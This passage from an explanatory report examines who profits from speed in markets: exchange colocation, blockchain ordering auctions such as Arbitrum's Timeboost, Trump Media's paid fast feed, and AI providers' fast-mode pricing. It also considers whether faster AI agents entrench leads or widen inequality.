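| Fixed ranking | Three | As GPT-4.1 | 18% | 47% | about 1,200 |
| Ranking random for each sale | Three | First offer | 10% | 30% | 1,000 |

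If an agent takes the first reply it gets, contacting more businesses makes sales more concentrated. In Microsoft's market, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o sent only about 5 to 10 messages per customer, however many businesses the search returned, so a fast business could benefit from its speed only if the agent messaged it.

It is also hard for one seller to keep answering first. Queues and slow tool calls can change which of two similar agents replies first. A restaurant could use a simple program that looks up its prices in milliseconds, but its competitors could do the same, and the order of replies might then depend on tiny differences in network delay.

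The agents also have to keep accepting the first acceptable offer after sellers have learned to exploit this. In Microsoft's market, a meal was worth twice its average price to the customer, so a fast seller could charge almost double the average and still be accepted. The experiment could not show whether sellers would do this, because its sellers did not adapt and its markets did not repeat. Customers could respond by telling their agents to collect several offers. But they would first have to notice that they were overpaying, and participants in Project Deal failed to notice differences between their agents that were much larger than the difference one late offer might make.

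Finally, answering first helps a seller only if the marketplace lets an early reply settle the sale. A platform could hold all offers for a set period, or run an auction in which speed does not matter. In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026), sellers submit sealed bids and the customer takes the best one. *The Effects of Latency on a Progressive Second-Price Auction* (2025) simulated 100 buyers who could keep revising their bids. Half had 17 times the latency of the other half but were otherwise identical, and both halves ended with the same gain.

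A marketplace that relays every message, as Microsoft's does, could also deliver one seller's offer before the others. Buying agents with first-proposal bias would then favour that seller, even if its agent was the slowest to answer.

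## Who profits when a place at the front of the queue is sold?

When agents race to act first, the owner of the queue that orders their actions can charge for a place near the front. An ordering right is the power to decide whose action the system processes first, or a paid entitlement to influence that decision. Stock exchanges have sold such entitlements for years, and some blockchains auction them. The queue's owner then receives part of the gain from being fast, even if it never races.

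### What stock exchanges earn from speed

Exchanges sell speed mainly through colocation and fast data feeds, which let a firm see quotes and trades sooner than it would on the public feed. Budish, Lee and Shim (2019), in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, estimate from company filings that the three main American exchange groups earned $675 million to $790 million from these services in 2015. Assuming 10 percent annual growth, they estimate $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion for 2022.

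Exchanges earn much less from trading fees. Their average fee in 2015 was about one cent per hundred shares for each side of a trade. American rules let every listed share trade on every exchange, and traders' software can compare all the exchanges at once, so an exchange that raised its fee would lose business. Exchanges don't face this competition when they sell fast connections, because a fast connection to Nasdaq doesn't help a firm reach a stale quote on the New York Stock Exchange. A firm that races on both has to buy a connection from each.

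The three fast firms in the earlier example together spent 9 cents a minute on speed and recovered it from investors. If the exchange sells that speed, it can end up with as much as the whole 9 cents.

### Why an exchange would keep the race going

A batch auction, which collects orders over a set interval and processes them together, would remove most of the gain from arriving first. Budish and colleagues ask whether exchanges would adopt one voluntarily. The table shows a simplified version of their argument for two exchanges, with invented profits in millions of dollars a year.

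| | The other exchange keeps the race | The other exchange ends the race |
|---|---|---|
| This exchange keeps the race | 5 | 0 |
| This exchange ends the race | 8 | 0 |

If both exchanges keep the speed race, each earns 5 a year from selling speed. If only one ends it, that exchange attracts investors with narrower spreads, charges them a higher fee and earns 8. But if the other exchange copies it, competition drives the fee back down, neither has any speed to sell, and both earn nothing. An exchange that expects a rival to copy it within a year is therefore choosing between earning 8 once and earning 5 every year.

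The exchanges can keep the race going in this way without agreeing to. The large exchanges had not adopted the reform when Budish and colleagues revised their paper in 2022. This fits the theory, although the cost and risk of launching a new kind of market could also explain it. In the paper's model, a new design would succeed once somebody launched it, but exchanges lack a reason to go first. Budish and colleagues suggest that a short period of exclusivity for the first exchange might provide one.

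### How transaction order becomes worth money

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers keep. New transactions join it in groups called blocks, and the order of the transactions matters because each one starts from the result of the one before it.

Suppose a program on a blockchain holds 100 ether (Ethereum's currency) and $200,000 in digital dollars. Anyone can swap one for the other. The program keeps the product of the two amounts constant, so its price changes only when somebody trades.

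1. Ether costs $2,000 everywhere, including in the pool.
2. News raises the price on ordinary exchanges to $2,205, but the pool still starts selling at $2,000.
3. An automated trader, known as a searcher, pays the pool $10,000 and receives 4.76 ether. The pool now holds $210,000 and 95.24 ether, so its price is $2,205.
4. The searcher sells the 4.76 ether elsewhere for $10,500 and makes $500 before fees.

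A second searcher who arrives a moment later gains nothing. The $500 comes from the people who put their money in the pool. They are in the same position as the owner of a stale quote, except that this kind of pool cannot cancel its offer. The profit grows roughly with the square of the price change, so a rise to $2,101, about half as large, would yield $125.

Whoever orders the transactions decides which searcher goes first, and can sell the first place or take it. If two searchers can make the same trade for a $500 profit, each will pay almost $500 to go first. Extractable value is the profit available from reordering, inserting or leaving out transactions. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian et al., 2019) was the first paper to formalize it, according to *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization* (Messias and Torres, 2025).

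Ethereum gets a new block about every 12 seconds, added by a participant called the proposer. Proposers can leave the ordering of transactions to specialists called builders. Searchers send builders their transactions with an offer of payment, each builder assembles a whole block, and the builders bid for the proposer to use theirs. In the example, a searcher might pay a builder $450 to go first and keep $50, and the builder might pass $430 on to the proposer and keep $20. The proposer needs neither speed nor trading skill to earn this, because nobody else can add that block.

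Building could become concentrated because a builder that wins often is more useful to searchers, who then send it more transactions, which make its next block more valuable. Mamageishvili, Schlegel and Taslimi (2026), in *Just-in-Time Resale in an Ahead-of-Time Auction for Faster Execution*, consider searchers and builders less concentrated on Ethereum than on the Arbitrum network, where two firms dominated, though they say Ethereum's searcher market has become more concentrated over time. They give no market shares for builders, so their comparison doesn't show how concentrated building is.

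### An express lane sold by the minute

Arbitrum One is a network built on top of Ethereum. A single system, the sequencer, decides the order of all its transactions, and until 2025 it did so by time of arrival. Searchers therefore competed on speed, much as trading firms do. A trader replying to *The power of faster blocks*, a post on Arbitrum's research forum, complained of having to place servers as close as possible to the sequencer.

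In April 2025, Arbitrum introduced Timeboost, which auctioned a head start every minute. It was meant to reduce these races and the failed transactions they cause, and to bring some of the extractable value to the Arbitrum DAO, the organisation of token holders that governs the network.

1. Bidders had 45 seconds to submit sealed bids for the next minute.
2. The highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid, or a minimum price if nobody else bid.
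3. During the next minute, the sequencer processed the winner's transactions as they arrived and held everybody else's back for 200 milliseconds.

The winner's advantage came entirely from delaying the others. If a rival's transaction reached the sequencer 20 milliseconds after some news and the winner's arrived after 150, the rival's had to wait until 220 milliseconds, so the winner's went first. But the winner could not see or block other traders' pending transactions, and a rival more than 200 milliseconds ahead would still have beaten it.

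Messias and Torres studied 494,608 of these auctions, up to April 2026. Although 32 bidders won at least once, three won 99.74 percent of the rounds. The trading firms Selini Capital and Wintermute won about 46 percent and 32 percent, and Kairos, a service that resells access to the lane, won about 22 percent. These shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration, of about 3,600, compared with 1,300 for the London trading races. This does not show that the auction caused the concentration, because the same firms may already have been winning the races it replaced.

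The auction's design helps explain the result. A bidder had to pay for a whole minute, so the lane was worth most to the firm that could make the most trades in that minute. In the forum discussion of a later proposal, Offchain Labs' *[Constitutional] AIP* (2026), a small trader said that bidding against Wintermute was pointless because it had enough capital to exploit far more opportunities in the same minute. Yet on average, only 11 percent of the blocks in a round contained an express-lane transaction from the winner.

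Bidders also had to predict how profitable the next minute would be. Mamageishvili and colleagues found that the correlation between a round's top bid and the winner's profit was only 0.32 for Wintermute and 0.12 for Selini. Bids tracked profits better over an hour, so the firms could tell when the market was busy but not which minutes would be valuable. A firm that bids all day can average out such errors more easily than one with little money to lose.

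The firms that bought the express lane seem to have kept most of the gain. According to Messias and Torres, Wintermute paid 1,079 ether for the lane and made 2,267 from arbitrage in it, while Selini paid 1,009 and made 2,648. Mamageishvili and colleagues put Arbitrum's share much lower, at 12.5 percent of express-lane profits in early February 2026, but they counted only profitable trades, which makes the profits look larger.

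Owning the express lane did not give a trader control of the market, since after the launch about 64 percent of the arbitrage trades between Arbitrum and ordinary exchanges still used the regular lane, as did 89 percent of those that took place entirely on Arbitrum. Of the transactions sent through the express lane, 30 percent failed. Messias and Torres conclude that Timeboost moved spam into the express lane instead of ending it. Across the network, however, the failure rate fell slightly, from 13.8 to 12.6 percent, and Mamageishvili and colleagues cite Capponi and Zhu, who found less spam after the launch.

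### When the main bidders stopped competing

A second-price auction earns little if nobody makes a serious second bid. Timeboost had two serious bidders until February 12, 2026, when both began getting access through Kairos. Kairos bid for the whole minute and let searchers pay per transaction or by subscription. Mamageishvili and colleagues studied what happened after this change.

| Period in 2026 | Minimum price, in ether | Rounds with a bid | Won by Wintermute | Won by Selini | Won by Kairos | Price paid, as a share of the top bid |
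|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1–12 | 0.001 | 17,065 | 45% | 53% | 1% | 63% |
| February 12–18 | 0.001 | 8,593 | 0% | 0.2% | 99.6% | 43% |
| February 18–25 | 0.0075 | 194 | 73% | 4% | 24% | – |
| February 25 – March 12 | 0.001 | 21,837 | 11% | 10% | 78% | 15% |

Arbitrum tried to recover its income by raising the minimum price, but bidders stayed away from almost every round that week. After it restored the old minimum, all three usually bid again, though Wintermute and Selini mostly offered little more than it. A winner who bid $20 for a minute had earlier paid about $12.50, but Kairos now typically paid about $3 with the same bid.

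The two trading firms' profits stayed roughly the same, which suggests the change mostly moved money away from Arbitrum and created little new value. Nobody outside the three companies knows how they divided that money. Kairos spent about $151,000 on bids between February 1 and March 12 and received only $8,000 in payments visible on the blockchain. None of those payments came from Wintermute or Selini, which probably paid privately. Mamageishvili and colleagues describe the pattern as coordination but do not claim the firms agreed on it.

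By then Arbitrum was collecting very little from Timeboost. In the discussion of Offchain Labs' proposal, the advisory firm Entropy estimated that Timeboost captured 1.7 percent of the revenue from arbitrage within Arbitrum in March 2026, while Ethereum's builder auction captured 29 percent of the equivalent revenue on Ethereum. Entropy put Timeboost's income at about $2 million a year, and its total since launch at $7.5 million.

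### The designers close the lane

Offchain Labs, the company that develops Arbitrum, proposed in June 2026 to end Timeboost. Its main reasons were that few firms could build the tools to forecast and bid for a whole minute, and that a single-owner lane did not suit newer trading programs that must constantly update their prices. The token holders agreed. Arbitrum's *Upgrade notice for ArbOS 61* dates the switch to September 23, 2026, and its *Introduction to PGA (Priority Gas Auctions)* confirms that the express lane is shut.

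In the new system, each transaction carries its own bid. The sequencer collects transactions for 125 milliseconds and processes the highest bids first, using arrival time only to break ties. Transactions left waiting move up the queue after each round, so low bidders eventually get through. The DAO's treasury receives 97 percent of the fees. A searcher no longer has to buy a minute of priority to win one trade. One trader who said Timeboost had driven him off Arbitrum wrote that he would try to return.

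Evidence from Base, another network built on Ethereum, suggests that bids matter far more than speed in such auctions. In *Priority Gas Auction Cadence and Searcher Competition* (2026), Anchuri, Felten and Mamageishvili found that a lower bid won by arriving earlier in at most 1.9 to 2.7 percent of contested opportunities, weighted by value. All three work for Offchain Labs, but others can check the public transaction records they used.

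The length of each auction affects who gains. In July 2025, Base replaced one auction every two seconds with ten auctions of 200 milliseconds each. Searchers' fees fell, relative to a comparison group, by 59 percent of their earlier average. One reason is that prices move less in a shorter interval, so there is less to win. Pool owners may therefore lose less to arbitrage, while the queue's owner collects less.

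If the rounds become short enough, arrival time decides nearly everything again. Whoever sets their length therefore influences whether money or speed matters more. For two years, Offchain Labs can set the length on Arbitrum anywhere from 25 to 250 milliseconds without another vote. One participant in the forum discussion objected to this and asked for public notice before each change.

The end of Timeboost also shows how little the winners controlled. Two firms and a reseller had won almost every round for over a year, but they had a head start only because the sequencer delayed everybody else, and the token holders could vote to stop that. Wintermute and Selini still have their capital and skill, so they may do well in the new auction too, but it had run for only ten weeks by early December 2026.

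### Selling early news

The owner of a data source can sell faster access without letting buyers change the order of transactions. Arbitrum describes its Fast Feed as a paid stream that shows each transaction after the sequencer has ordered it but before the full block is released, so subscribers can react sooner.

A more controversial case began on July 16, 2026, when Trump Media, the company behind the social network Truth Social, announced a paid high-speed feed of posts from the network's highest-ranking accounts. The account with the most followers belongs to President Donald Trump, whose posts can move markets. Condon (2026) reported for the Associated Press that day, in *Trump media firm plans to sell high speed access*, that Trump is also the company's largest shareholder and would benefit directly.

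The announcement gave no price, but Reuters reported one a day later in *Trump Media pitched US$100,000 fee for fastest feed of US president's posts* (2026). On August 1, Allyn's *For sale* (2026) reported that the fee was up to $100,000 a month and that experts thought the service might violate insider trading laws. The feed had more than ten customers by August 11, according to Sunil's *Trump Media says Wall Street are paying up to $100K* (2026). By late October, they reportedly included Bloomberg and the trading firms Susquehanna and Jump Trading (Ehsan, *Wall Street Is Paying Trump's Company to See His Posts First*, 2026).

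The subscribers do not seem to receive posts before publication, although many headlines called this early access. According to Novaknown's *Trump's Company Sells Fast Traders a Head Start on His Official Posts* (2026), each post becomes public for everyone at once, and customers pay for faster delivery and automatic detection. A program that trades within milliseconds can still profit from that speed. San Francisco sued Trump Media in September over what it alleges is an insider-trading scheme.

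In a statement that Techdirt quotes, the company describes the feed as a replacement for monitoring posts by hand. Other platforms also sell fast access to their data, but critics object to the president's involvement in this feed. Kathleen Clark, a law professor who studies conflicts of interest, told the Associated Press that Trump was selling "expedited, privileged access to information about what he is doing as president". American conflict-of-interest law does not cover the president.

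Like an exchange that sells colocation, Trump Media earns money from each customer, whichever one wins the trades. It can earn up to $1.2 million a year from each. Unlike an exchange, it sells news that its own largest shareholder creates. Techdirt argues that the feed will lose nearly all its value when Trump leaves office. If so, the company's power over traders depends on his position rather than its technology.

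### When does selling priority let newcomers in?

Who profits depends partly on whether the owner sells the front place in large or small lots. Suppose a minute brings 20 opportunities. A large firm can make $1 from each, while a newcomer can make $2 from one, because it knows that market better, and nothing from the rest. In an auction for the whole minute, the large firm would pay up to $20 and the newcomer up to $2, so the large firm wins and pays $2. If each opportunity has its own auction, the newcomer wins the one it knows for about $1 and makes a profit of about $1.

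Selling priority one transaction at a time gives specialists, and firms with good ideas but little capital, a chance at the front of the queue. It does not make the other competitors equal. A newcomer that is worse at everything, and could make only 50 cents from each opportunity, would still lose all 20 auctions.

More bidders can raise the owner's income without changing who wins, so high revenue from an auction is poor evidence that the auction is open. On February 17, 2026, an unidentified account began bidding against Kairos in the Timeboost auction, for a time with bids less than one percent below Kairos's usual one. Over about a day, the account won only 13 rounds but set the price in 1,238. Kairos had been paying little more than 0.001 ether a round. It now often paid between 0.003 and 0.004 but still got the lane almost every time.

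When the owner sells the same service to everyone, as with colocation or a data feed, no buyer can shut out the rest by outbidding them. But a flat fee favours firms that trade a lot. If the fee is $100,000 a month, a firm that makes a million trades a month pays 10 cents per trade, while one that makes a thousand pays $100. Charging by use, as AI companies do for faster responses from their models, makes it cheaper to start small.

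Rules for renewal can also protect existing customers. Under the terms in *[Constitutional] AIP Fast Feed*, Arbitrum sells at most 200 one-day tickets to its feed at a time, for $17 or more each, and reserves the first half of each day for subscribers who want to renew. Offchain Labs says this stops a rich buyer from taking every ticket. But if all 200 holders renewed, a newcomer couldn't get one. The price roughly doubles after each day the feed sells out, which limits how long that could last. After a week of full sales, a ticket that started at $17 would cost more than $2,000, and some holders would probably give theirs up.

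## Who can obtain faster AI agents, and can they keep the lead?

An operator can speed up its agent by choosing a smaller model, paying its provider for faster service, or improving the software and tools around the model. The advantage from each method lasts only until rivals do the same, so it matters who can buy speed and how quickly others catch up.

### What makes a model write faster

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token its chips must read the parameters in use from memory. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters per token and stores each in one byte. If its chips together read 5 trillion bytes per second, each token takes 20 milliseconds, so the model writes 50 tokens per second.

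A model a tenth of the size of the example model would write 500 tokens per second. Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, a post for the chip company Cerebras, likewise says that larger models respond more slowly because they need more computation and have to move more data. Lower numerical precision also reduces the amount of data that has to be read. With 4 bits per parameter instead of 8, the example model would write 100 tokens per second.

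Both methods save money but can reduce quality. In the video-game tests by Pan and colleagues, where small fast models mostly scored poorly, Jev cost 1 cent per task and the much slower GPT-6.1 Sol cost 51 cents. An operator that can accept a simpler model may therefore get a faster agent and spend less.

Speeding up a model without making it worse usually costs money. One way to do it is to serve fewer customers at once. Providers process requests in batches because a single pass through the parameters can produce the next token for many requests, but each request adds some work. If each adds 0.2 milliseconds to the 20 milliseconds in the example, the results are as follows.

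| Requests per batch | Time per pass | Tokens per second for each customer | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 ms | 25 | 2,500 |
| 10 | 22 ms | 45 | 455 |

The smaller batch makes each customer's model 1.8 times as fast, but the same chips produce less than a fifth as many tokens, so each token costs 5.5 times as much.

Another way is to draft several tokens ahead. A small model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. It keeps the guesses up to the first one it rejects and then adds a token of its own. If it accepts each guess with probability a, and the small model drafts k tokens, the average number of tokens per pass is

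(1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

With four guesses and an acceptance rate of 80 percent, each pass of the large model yields 3.4 tokens on average. When the text is harder to predict and the rate is 40 percent, each pass yields 1.6. With a suitable acceptance rule, the quality stays the same because the large model determines which guesses are accepted, but the chips waste some work on rejected guesses.

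Specialised hardware can shorten the reading time itself. Cerebras makes chips from whole silicon wafers, with memory right next to the processors.

Being close to the server matters much less for these agents than for trading firms. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a server 4,000 kilometres away adds 40 milliseconds to each round trip, or 0.8 seconds over 20 steps.

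Some delays come from outside the model. OpenAI reports that its engineers used GPT-6 Astra to find a memory problem that was slowing sessions of Codex, its coding agent, in a test environment. The fix made each turn 25 times as fast but raised peak memory use by about 30 percent. An agent can also finish sooner by writing less, and OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its newest models get better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens.

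### What providers charge for speed

OpenAI and Anthropic both sell faster versions of their models. The table uses prices from OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The speeds are the maximums the companies report.

| Model and service | Speed compared with standard | Price per million output tokens | Price compared with standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Standard | 1 | $50 | 1 |
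| GPT-6 Astra, Fast | up to 2.5 times | $100 | 2 times |
| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast | up to 8 times | $300 | 6 times |
| Claude Fable 5.2, standard | 1 | $40 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, fast mode | up to 2.5 times | $80 | 2 times |

For the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, Ultrafast costs only three times the standard rate, or $120 per million output tokens, until the end of February 2027. The price then doubles. OpenAI takes 30 percent off the standard rate for background requests if the customer will wait up to two hours for an answer, and 40 percent off for up to eight hours. From March, a million output tokens will therefore cost $24 with the eight-hour wait and $240 with Ultrafast.

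Some customers have to choose between speed and quality. Claude Opus 5.5 in fast mode costs $40 per million output tokens, the same as the more capable Fable 5.2 at ordinary speed.

The actual speeds are harder to establish than the multiples. The article *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists Claude Opus 5 at 52.8 tokens per second at standard speed. Vercel, which relays customers' requests to many AI models, reports a median of 84 tokens per second for GPT-6 Astra in Fast mode and a median wait of 1.1 seconds for the first token. According to OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), the older GPT-5.6 Sol reached up to 750 tokens per second on Cerebras chips, up to 14 times its standard speed. Er puts that speed at 11 times that of Claude Fable 5 and 5 times that of Claude Opus 4.8 in fast mode.

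These figures describe how fast a model writes once it has started. Anthropic's *Fast mode* says that the gain is mainly in output speed, not the time to the first token, so long answers benefit far more than short ones. Suppose the first token takes 1.1 seconds and fast mode raises output from 50 to 125 tokens per second. Fast mode then cuts the time for a 500-token answer from 11.1 seconds to 5.1, but it cuts the time for a 20-token answer, such as an agent's "accept" and a price, only from 1.5 seconds to 1.26.

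Extra speed became much cheaper during 2026. Anthropic's fast mode launched early in the year at six times the standard rate for 2.5 times the speed, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. The fast price for its Opus models fell from $150 per million output tokens on versions 4.6 and 4.7 to $50 on 4.8 and $40 on 5.5. OpenAI also made speed cheaper. In May, Codex users paid 2 to 2.5 times as many credits for 1.5 times the speed, according to OpenAI's *Speed*. By the end of July, OpenAI was selling developers GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 2.5 times the standard speed for twice the standard price.

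### Who gets the fastest service first?

OpenAI and Cerebras announced a partnership in January 2026. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes its first product, a smaller coding model that wrote more than 1,000 tokens per second. OpenAI released the model as a preview to ChatGPT Pro subscribers while the two companies expanded data-centre capacity.

Access to Ultrafast was narrower still when OpenAI previewed it on August 13 with the slogan "turning speed into a competitive advantage". OpenAI chose the first customers. In *Stay updated on Ultrafast mode*, it told others that capacity was limited and that it would select them based on availability and how well their work suited the service. The trading firm Jane Street was an early customer. John Crepezzi, who works on AI assistants there, praised the speed for helping developers work alongside the model but did not mention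 using it to trade.

The exclusive period ended seven weeks later, when OpenAI offered Ultrafast with the newer GPT-6 Astra through its API, which lets other companies' software use its models. This version ran on Nvidia graphics processors, according to Harris (2026) in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, a post for the chip maker. OpenAI could therefore sell a very fast service without depending on a single supplier of unusual chips. It widened access again in November, according to Keverenge (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

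Ordinary fast modes are easier to get. In mid-2026, developers who wanted fast mode for Claude Opus 4.8 through the API had to ask an account manager or join a waiting list. With Opus 5.5, any organisation on one of Anthropic's ordinary paid tiers can switch it on. Subscribers to its coding tool, Claude Code, pay for it separately, even if they have not used up the usage included in their subscription.

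Customers who can afford faster agents still face a few obstacles. As of late 2026, for example, OpenAI does not offer GPT-6 Astra in *Fast mode* to customers who need their data to stay in the European Union.

Buyers also get no guarantee of speed. OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* says that GPT-6 Astra has no latency guarantee in Fast mode. With older models, some enterprise customers may receive credits when the company misses its latency target. Both companies also limit how much fast traffic a customer may send. OpenAI advises customers who already send a million input tokens per minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50 percent every 15 minutes, because OpenAI may serve a sudden surge at standard speed. At that rate, a customer responding to news would need about an hour and a half to increase its traffic tenfold. Speed may therefore be hardest to get when it is most valuable. A large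 customer can avoid part of this problem by buying reserved capacity.

AI companies' own staff can use faster agents before a public launch. OpenAI says a group of its developers tested Ultrafast during the customer preview, for example to diagnose system failures and search research material. It does not say whether they had access before the first customers. Harris quotes Uday Ruddarraju, OpenAI's technology chief for computing, as saying the company used its "internal models" to speed up inference on Nvidia's chips. This suggests that staff also work with models customers cannot buy, but it does not show how far ahead those models are.

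### How much does a faster model speed up an agent?

Suppose a task takes an agent 20 steps. In each step, the agent writes 500 tokens and then waits 5 seconds for a tool. At 50 tokens per second, each step takes 10 + 5 = 15 seconds, and the whole task takes 300 seconds. The table shows how much time a faster model saves. The last column gives the price of the 10,000 output tokens at GPT-6 Astra's rates.

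| Output speed | Inference per step | Whole task | Overall gain | Cost of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens per second | 10 s | 300 s | – | $0.50 |
| 125 (2.5 times faster) | 4 s | 180 s | 1.7-fold | $1.00 |
| 400 (8 times) | 1.25 s | 125 s | 2.4-fold | $3.00 |
| 1,000 (20 times) | 0.5 s | 110 s | 2.7-fold | – |
| Unlimited | 0 s | 100 s | 3-fold | – |

A model that writes 20 times as fast makes the agent only 2.7 times as fast, because the tools still take 100 seconds. If inference takes up a share p of the original time and becomes s times as fast, the overall gain is

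1 / (1 − p + p/s)

Here p is two thirds and s is 20. Computer engineers call this relationship Amdahl's law. The gain would be smaller still if the agent also waited for the first token. Adding Vercel's 1.1 seconds to every step lengthens each total by 22 seconds, so the 20-fold faster model would make the agent 2.4 times as fast.

Each second saved also costs more at the faster tier. Moving from Standard to Fast saves 120 seconds for 50 cents, or 0.4 cents per second. Moving from Fast to Ultrafast saves another 55 seconds for $2, or 3.6 cents per second.

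Once a model is fast, reducing tool delay saves more time than speeding up the model further. Halving the tool delay cuts the total time from 300 seconds to 250 (17 percent) for the agent with the slowest model, and from 110 seconds to 60 (45 percent) for the agent with the 1,000-token model. A firm that runs its own database or has a direct connection to a supplier may therefore gain more from faster tools than from the most expensive model service, and a rival cannot buy that advantage from OpenAI or Anthropic.

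If the first agent to finish gets everything, finishing in 110 seconds instead of 125 may still decide who wins. But tool delays vary, and if a single call took 20 seconds longer than usual, the faster agent would lose. Paying for the fastest model therefore improves an operator's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee a win.

### Does a lead pay for the next one?

A simple model, which is only an illustration, shows what a lead needs to become entrenched. Let E be the leader's edge this year in milliseconds. Rivals copy a share d of it during the year, and the leader spends its winnings on new equipment that adds g milliseconds. Then

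next year's edge = (1 − d) × E + g

The edge stops changing when it equals g/d. If rivals copy half the edge each year (d = 0.5) and the leader's winnings buy another 1 millisecond a year (g = 1), it settles at 2 milliseconds. A leader that starts 10 milliseconds ahead is 6 ahead after one year, 4 after two and 3 after three. Its edge keeps shrinking toward 2 milliseconds but doesn't disappear as long as the winnings continue.

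The result changes if the winnings depend on the size of the lead. Suppose each millisecond of edge earns enough to buy k milliseconds more. Next year's edge is then (1 − d + k) × E, so the lead grows only if k is greater than d. With d at 0.5, it grows by 10 percent a year if k is 0.6 and shrinks by 10 percent a year if k is 0.4. Nobody appears to have measured d, g or k for AI agents. There is evidence that some trading firms stayed ahead of others for years, but it doesn't show how much of that came from reinvested winnings and how much from skill.

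Several things can break the loop:

- **Outside capital.** A rival does not need past winnings if investors will pay for its equipment. If their money buys the rival r milliseconds a year, the edge settles at (g − r)/d. In the first example, r = 1 removes it completely.
- **Open-weight models.** Anyone can download these, so rivals can copy more of the leader's advantage. If d rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the edge settles at 1.25 milliseconds instead of 2. Sharp and colleagues point out that such models still require computing power and expertise to run well.
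- **A physical limit.** A leader that cannot get any faster gains nothing from spending more, so g falls to zero and the edge halves every year. The fastest firms on Eurex, who all react within nanoseconds of the shortest time possible, are close to this point.

If an operator rents its speed and its rivals can buy the same service a week later, they can copy almost all of its advantage as soon as they do. The operator keeps only the advantage it gets from using the same model better, such as through better tools or instructions.

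AI companies have also matched one another quickly. Anthropic introduced its fast mode early in 2026, and by the end of July OpenAI offered the same maximum speed gain for a lower premium. In November, Willison (2026) noted in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* that OpenAI's new flagship cost the same as Claude Fable 5.2 and that each was 20 percent cheaper than its predecessor. These examples suggest a high d for the speeds that companies sell, but they provide little evidence about any speed a company keeps for itself.

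### Will faster agents widen inequality?

Sharp and colleagues use the term agentic inequality for differences in power, opportunity and outcomes that arise because some people have more or better AI agents than others. They distinguish between whether someone has an agent, how good it is, and how many they can run. Speed is one of five parts of quality, alongside intelligence, reliability, the ability to use tools, and disposition, such as how aggressively an agent negotiates.

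They argue that agents differ from earlier technology because people can hand over whole tasks to large numbers of them, and because agents may compete directly with one another. One person's better bargaining agent might take something from others, which a faster word processor does not do. Advantages in number and quality can also multiply, since an operator with many good agents gains more than one with many worse agents or only a few good ones.

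The table sets out their main arguments, together with the replies that they themselves consider.

| How agents could widen the gap | How they could narrow it | What the argument mainly rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Large firms automate work and innovate with more agents than small firms can run | Cheap agents let start-ups do work that used to require a large staff | Number of agents |
| Companies' agents get the better of customers' agents in negotiations | Customers' agents compare prices and spot deception | Quality, mainly reasoning |
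| Wealthy people use premium agents to get better results from health care and the courts | Public agents fill in forms and claim benefits for everybody | Access and quality |
| Well-funded groups flood public consultations or spread propaganda | Citizens use agents to draft proposals and run campaigns | Number of agents |
| Providers charge more for better reasoning and faster answers | Cheap agents become good enough for most tasks | Quality, including speed |
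| Owners of software and data decide which agents may connect | Open standards let many agents connect | Access |

Only the fifth argument, which Sharp and colleagues call a "pay-to-perform" dynamic, centers on speed. They describe future competition between agents as high-speed, but suggest that strategic ability could determine who wins. Anthropic's Project Deal supports this emphasis on strategic ability, since people with the stronger model got better prices in a market where replying quickly gave no advantage.

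Spending money on more agents also buys more work than spending it on faster ones. At GPT-6 Astra's rates, $3 of output pays for one run of the 20-step task in Ultrafast mode, which takes about two minutes. The same money pays for six runs at standard speed, and six agents running in parallel finish them in five minutes. A company with a thousand claims to process or shops to compare would do better with more agents. Paying for speed makes sense mainly when someone else might finish first.

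The hope that agents will become good enough for everyone is weakest when agents race each other. A cheap agent that takes five minutes to compare insurance policies may serve its owner as well as an expensive one that takes two. But if both are trying to book the last hospital appointment, the cheap one will miss it because it is slower, however good it is in other respects.

Sharp and colleagues want researchers to explore "universal basic agency", a proposal to entitle every citizen to a certain level of AI assistance. A public agent running at standard speed could help people fill in forms, but it would not give them an equal chance when they compete on speed with people who pay for Ultrafast.

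Even with equal agents, people would get different results because some give clearer instructions or have better equipment. Sharp and colleagues expect people with better digital skills to benefit more at first, although agents that understand ordinary language could reduce the difference. They describe the effects of agents as largely unmeasured, so these are possible causes of inequality whose sizes have not been established.

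### Will speed give AI companies more power over everyone else?

A broader concern is that power will go to the companies that supply the agents. According to Sharp and colleagues, only a few large firms can afford to train leading models, and customers who rely on those firms' services become dependent on them. Neither effect depends on speed, since a company that owned the only capable model would have the same power even if the model took a minute to answer.

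Fast service adds to this dependence because a supplier can change its terms at short notice. Anthropic deprecated fast mode for Claude Opus 4.7 on June 25, 2026 and removed it on July 24. Customers that had built their business on that model had a month to switch models or accept ordinary speed. The price that OpenAI's Ultrafast customers pay for GPT-6.2 Astra is set to double in March. When capacity is scarce, a supplier can also decide which of two competing customers gets fast service, as OpenAI could during the August preview.

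Competition limits this power. A customer that dislikes OpenAI's terms can buy fast service from Anthropic, or may be able to run an open-weight model on rented chips. The limit is weaker for a customer that needs the fastest capable model, because fewer companies supply one.

The argument that depends most on speed is that faster models could help a laboratory improve its next models sooner, including by making them faster still. This is the case in the illustration where winnings grow with the lead. OpenAI provides some evidence of such a loop. It uses its models to improve the software that runs them, and it says researchers who used to run experiments overnight could fit several rounds into a working day with Ultrafast.

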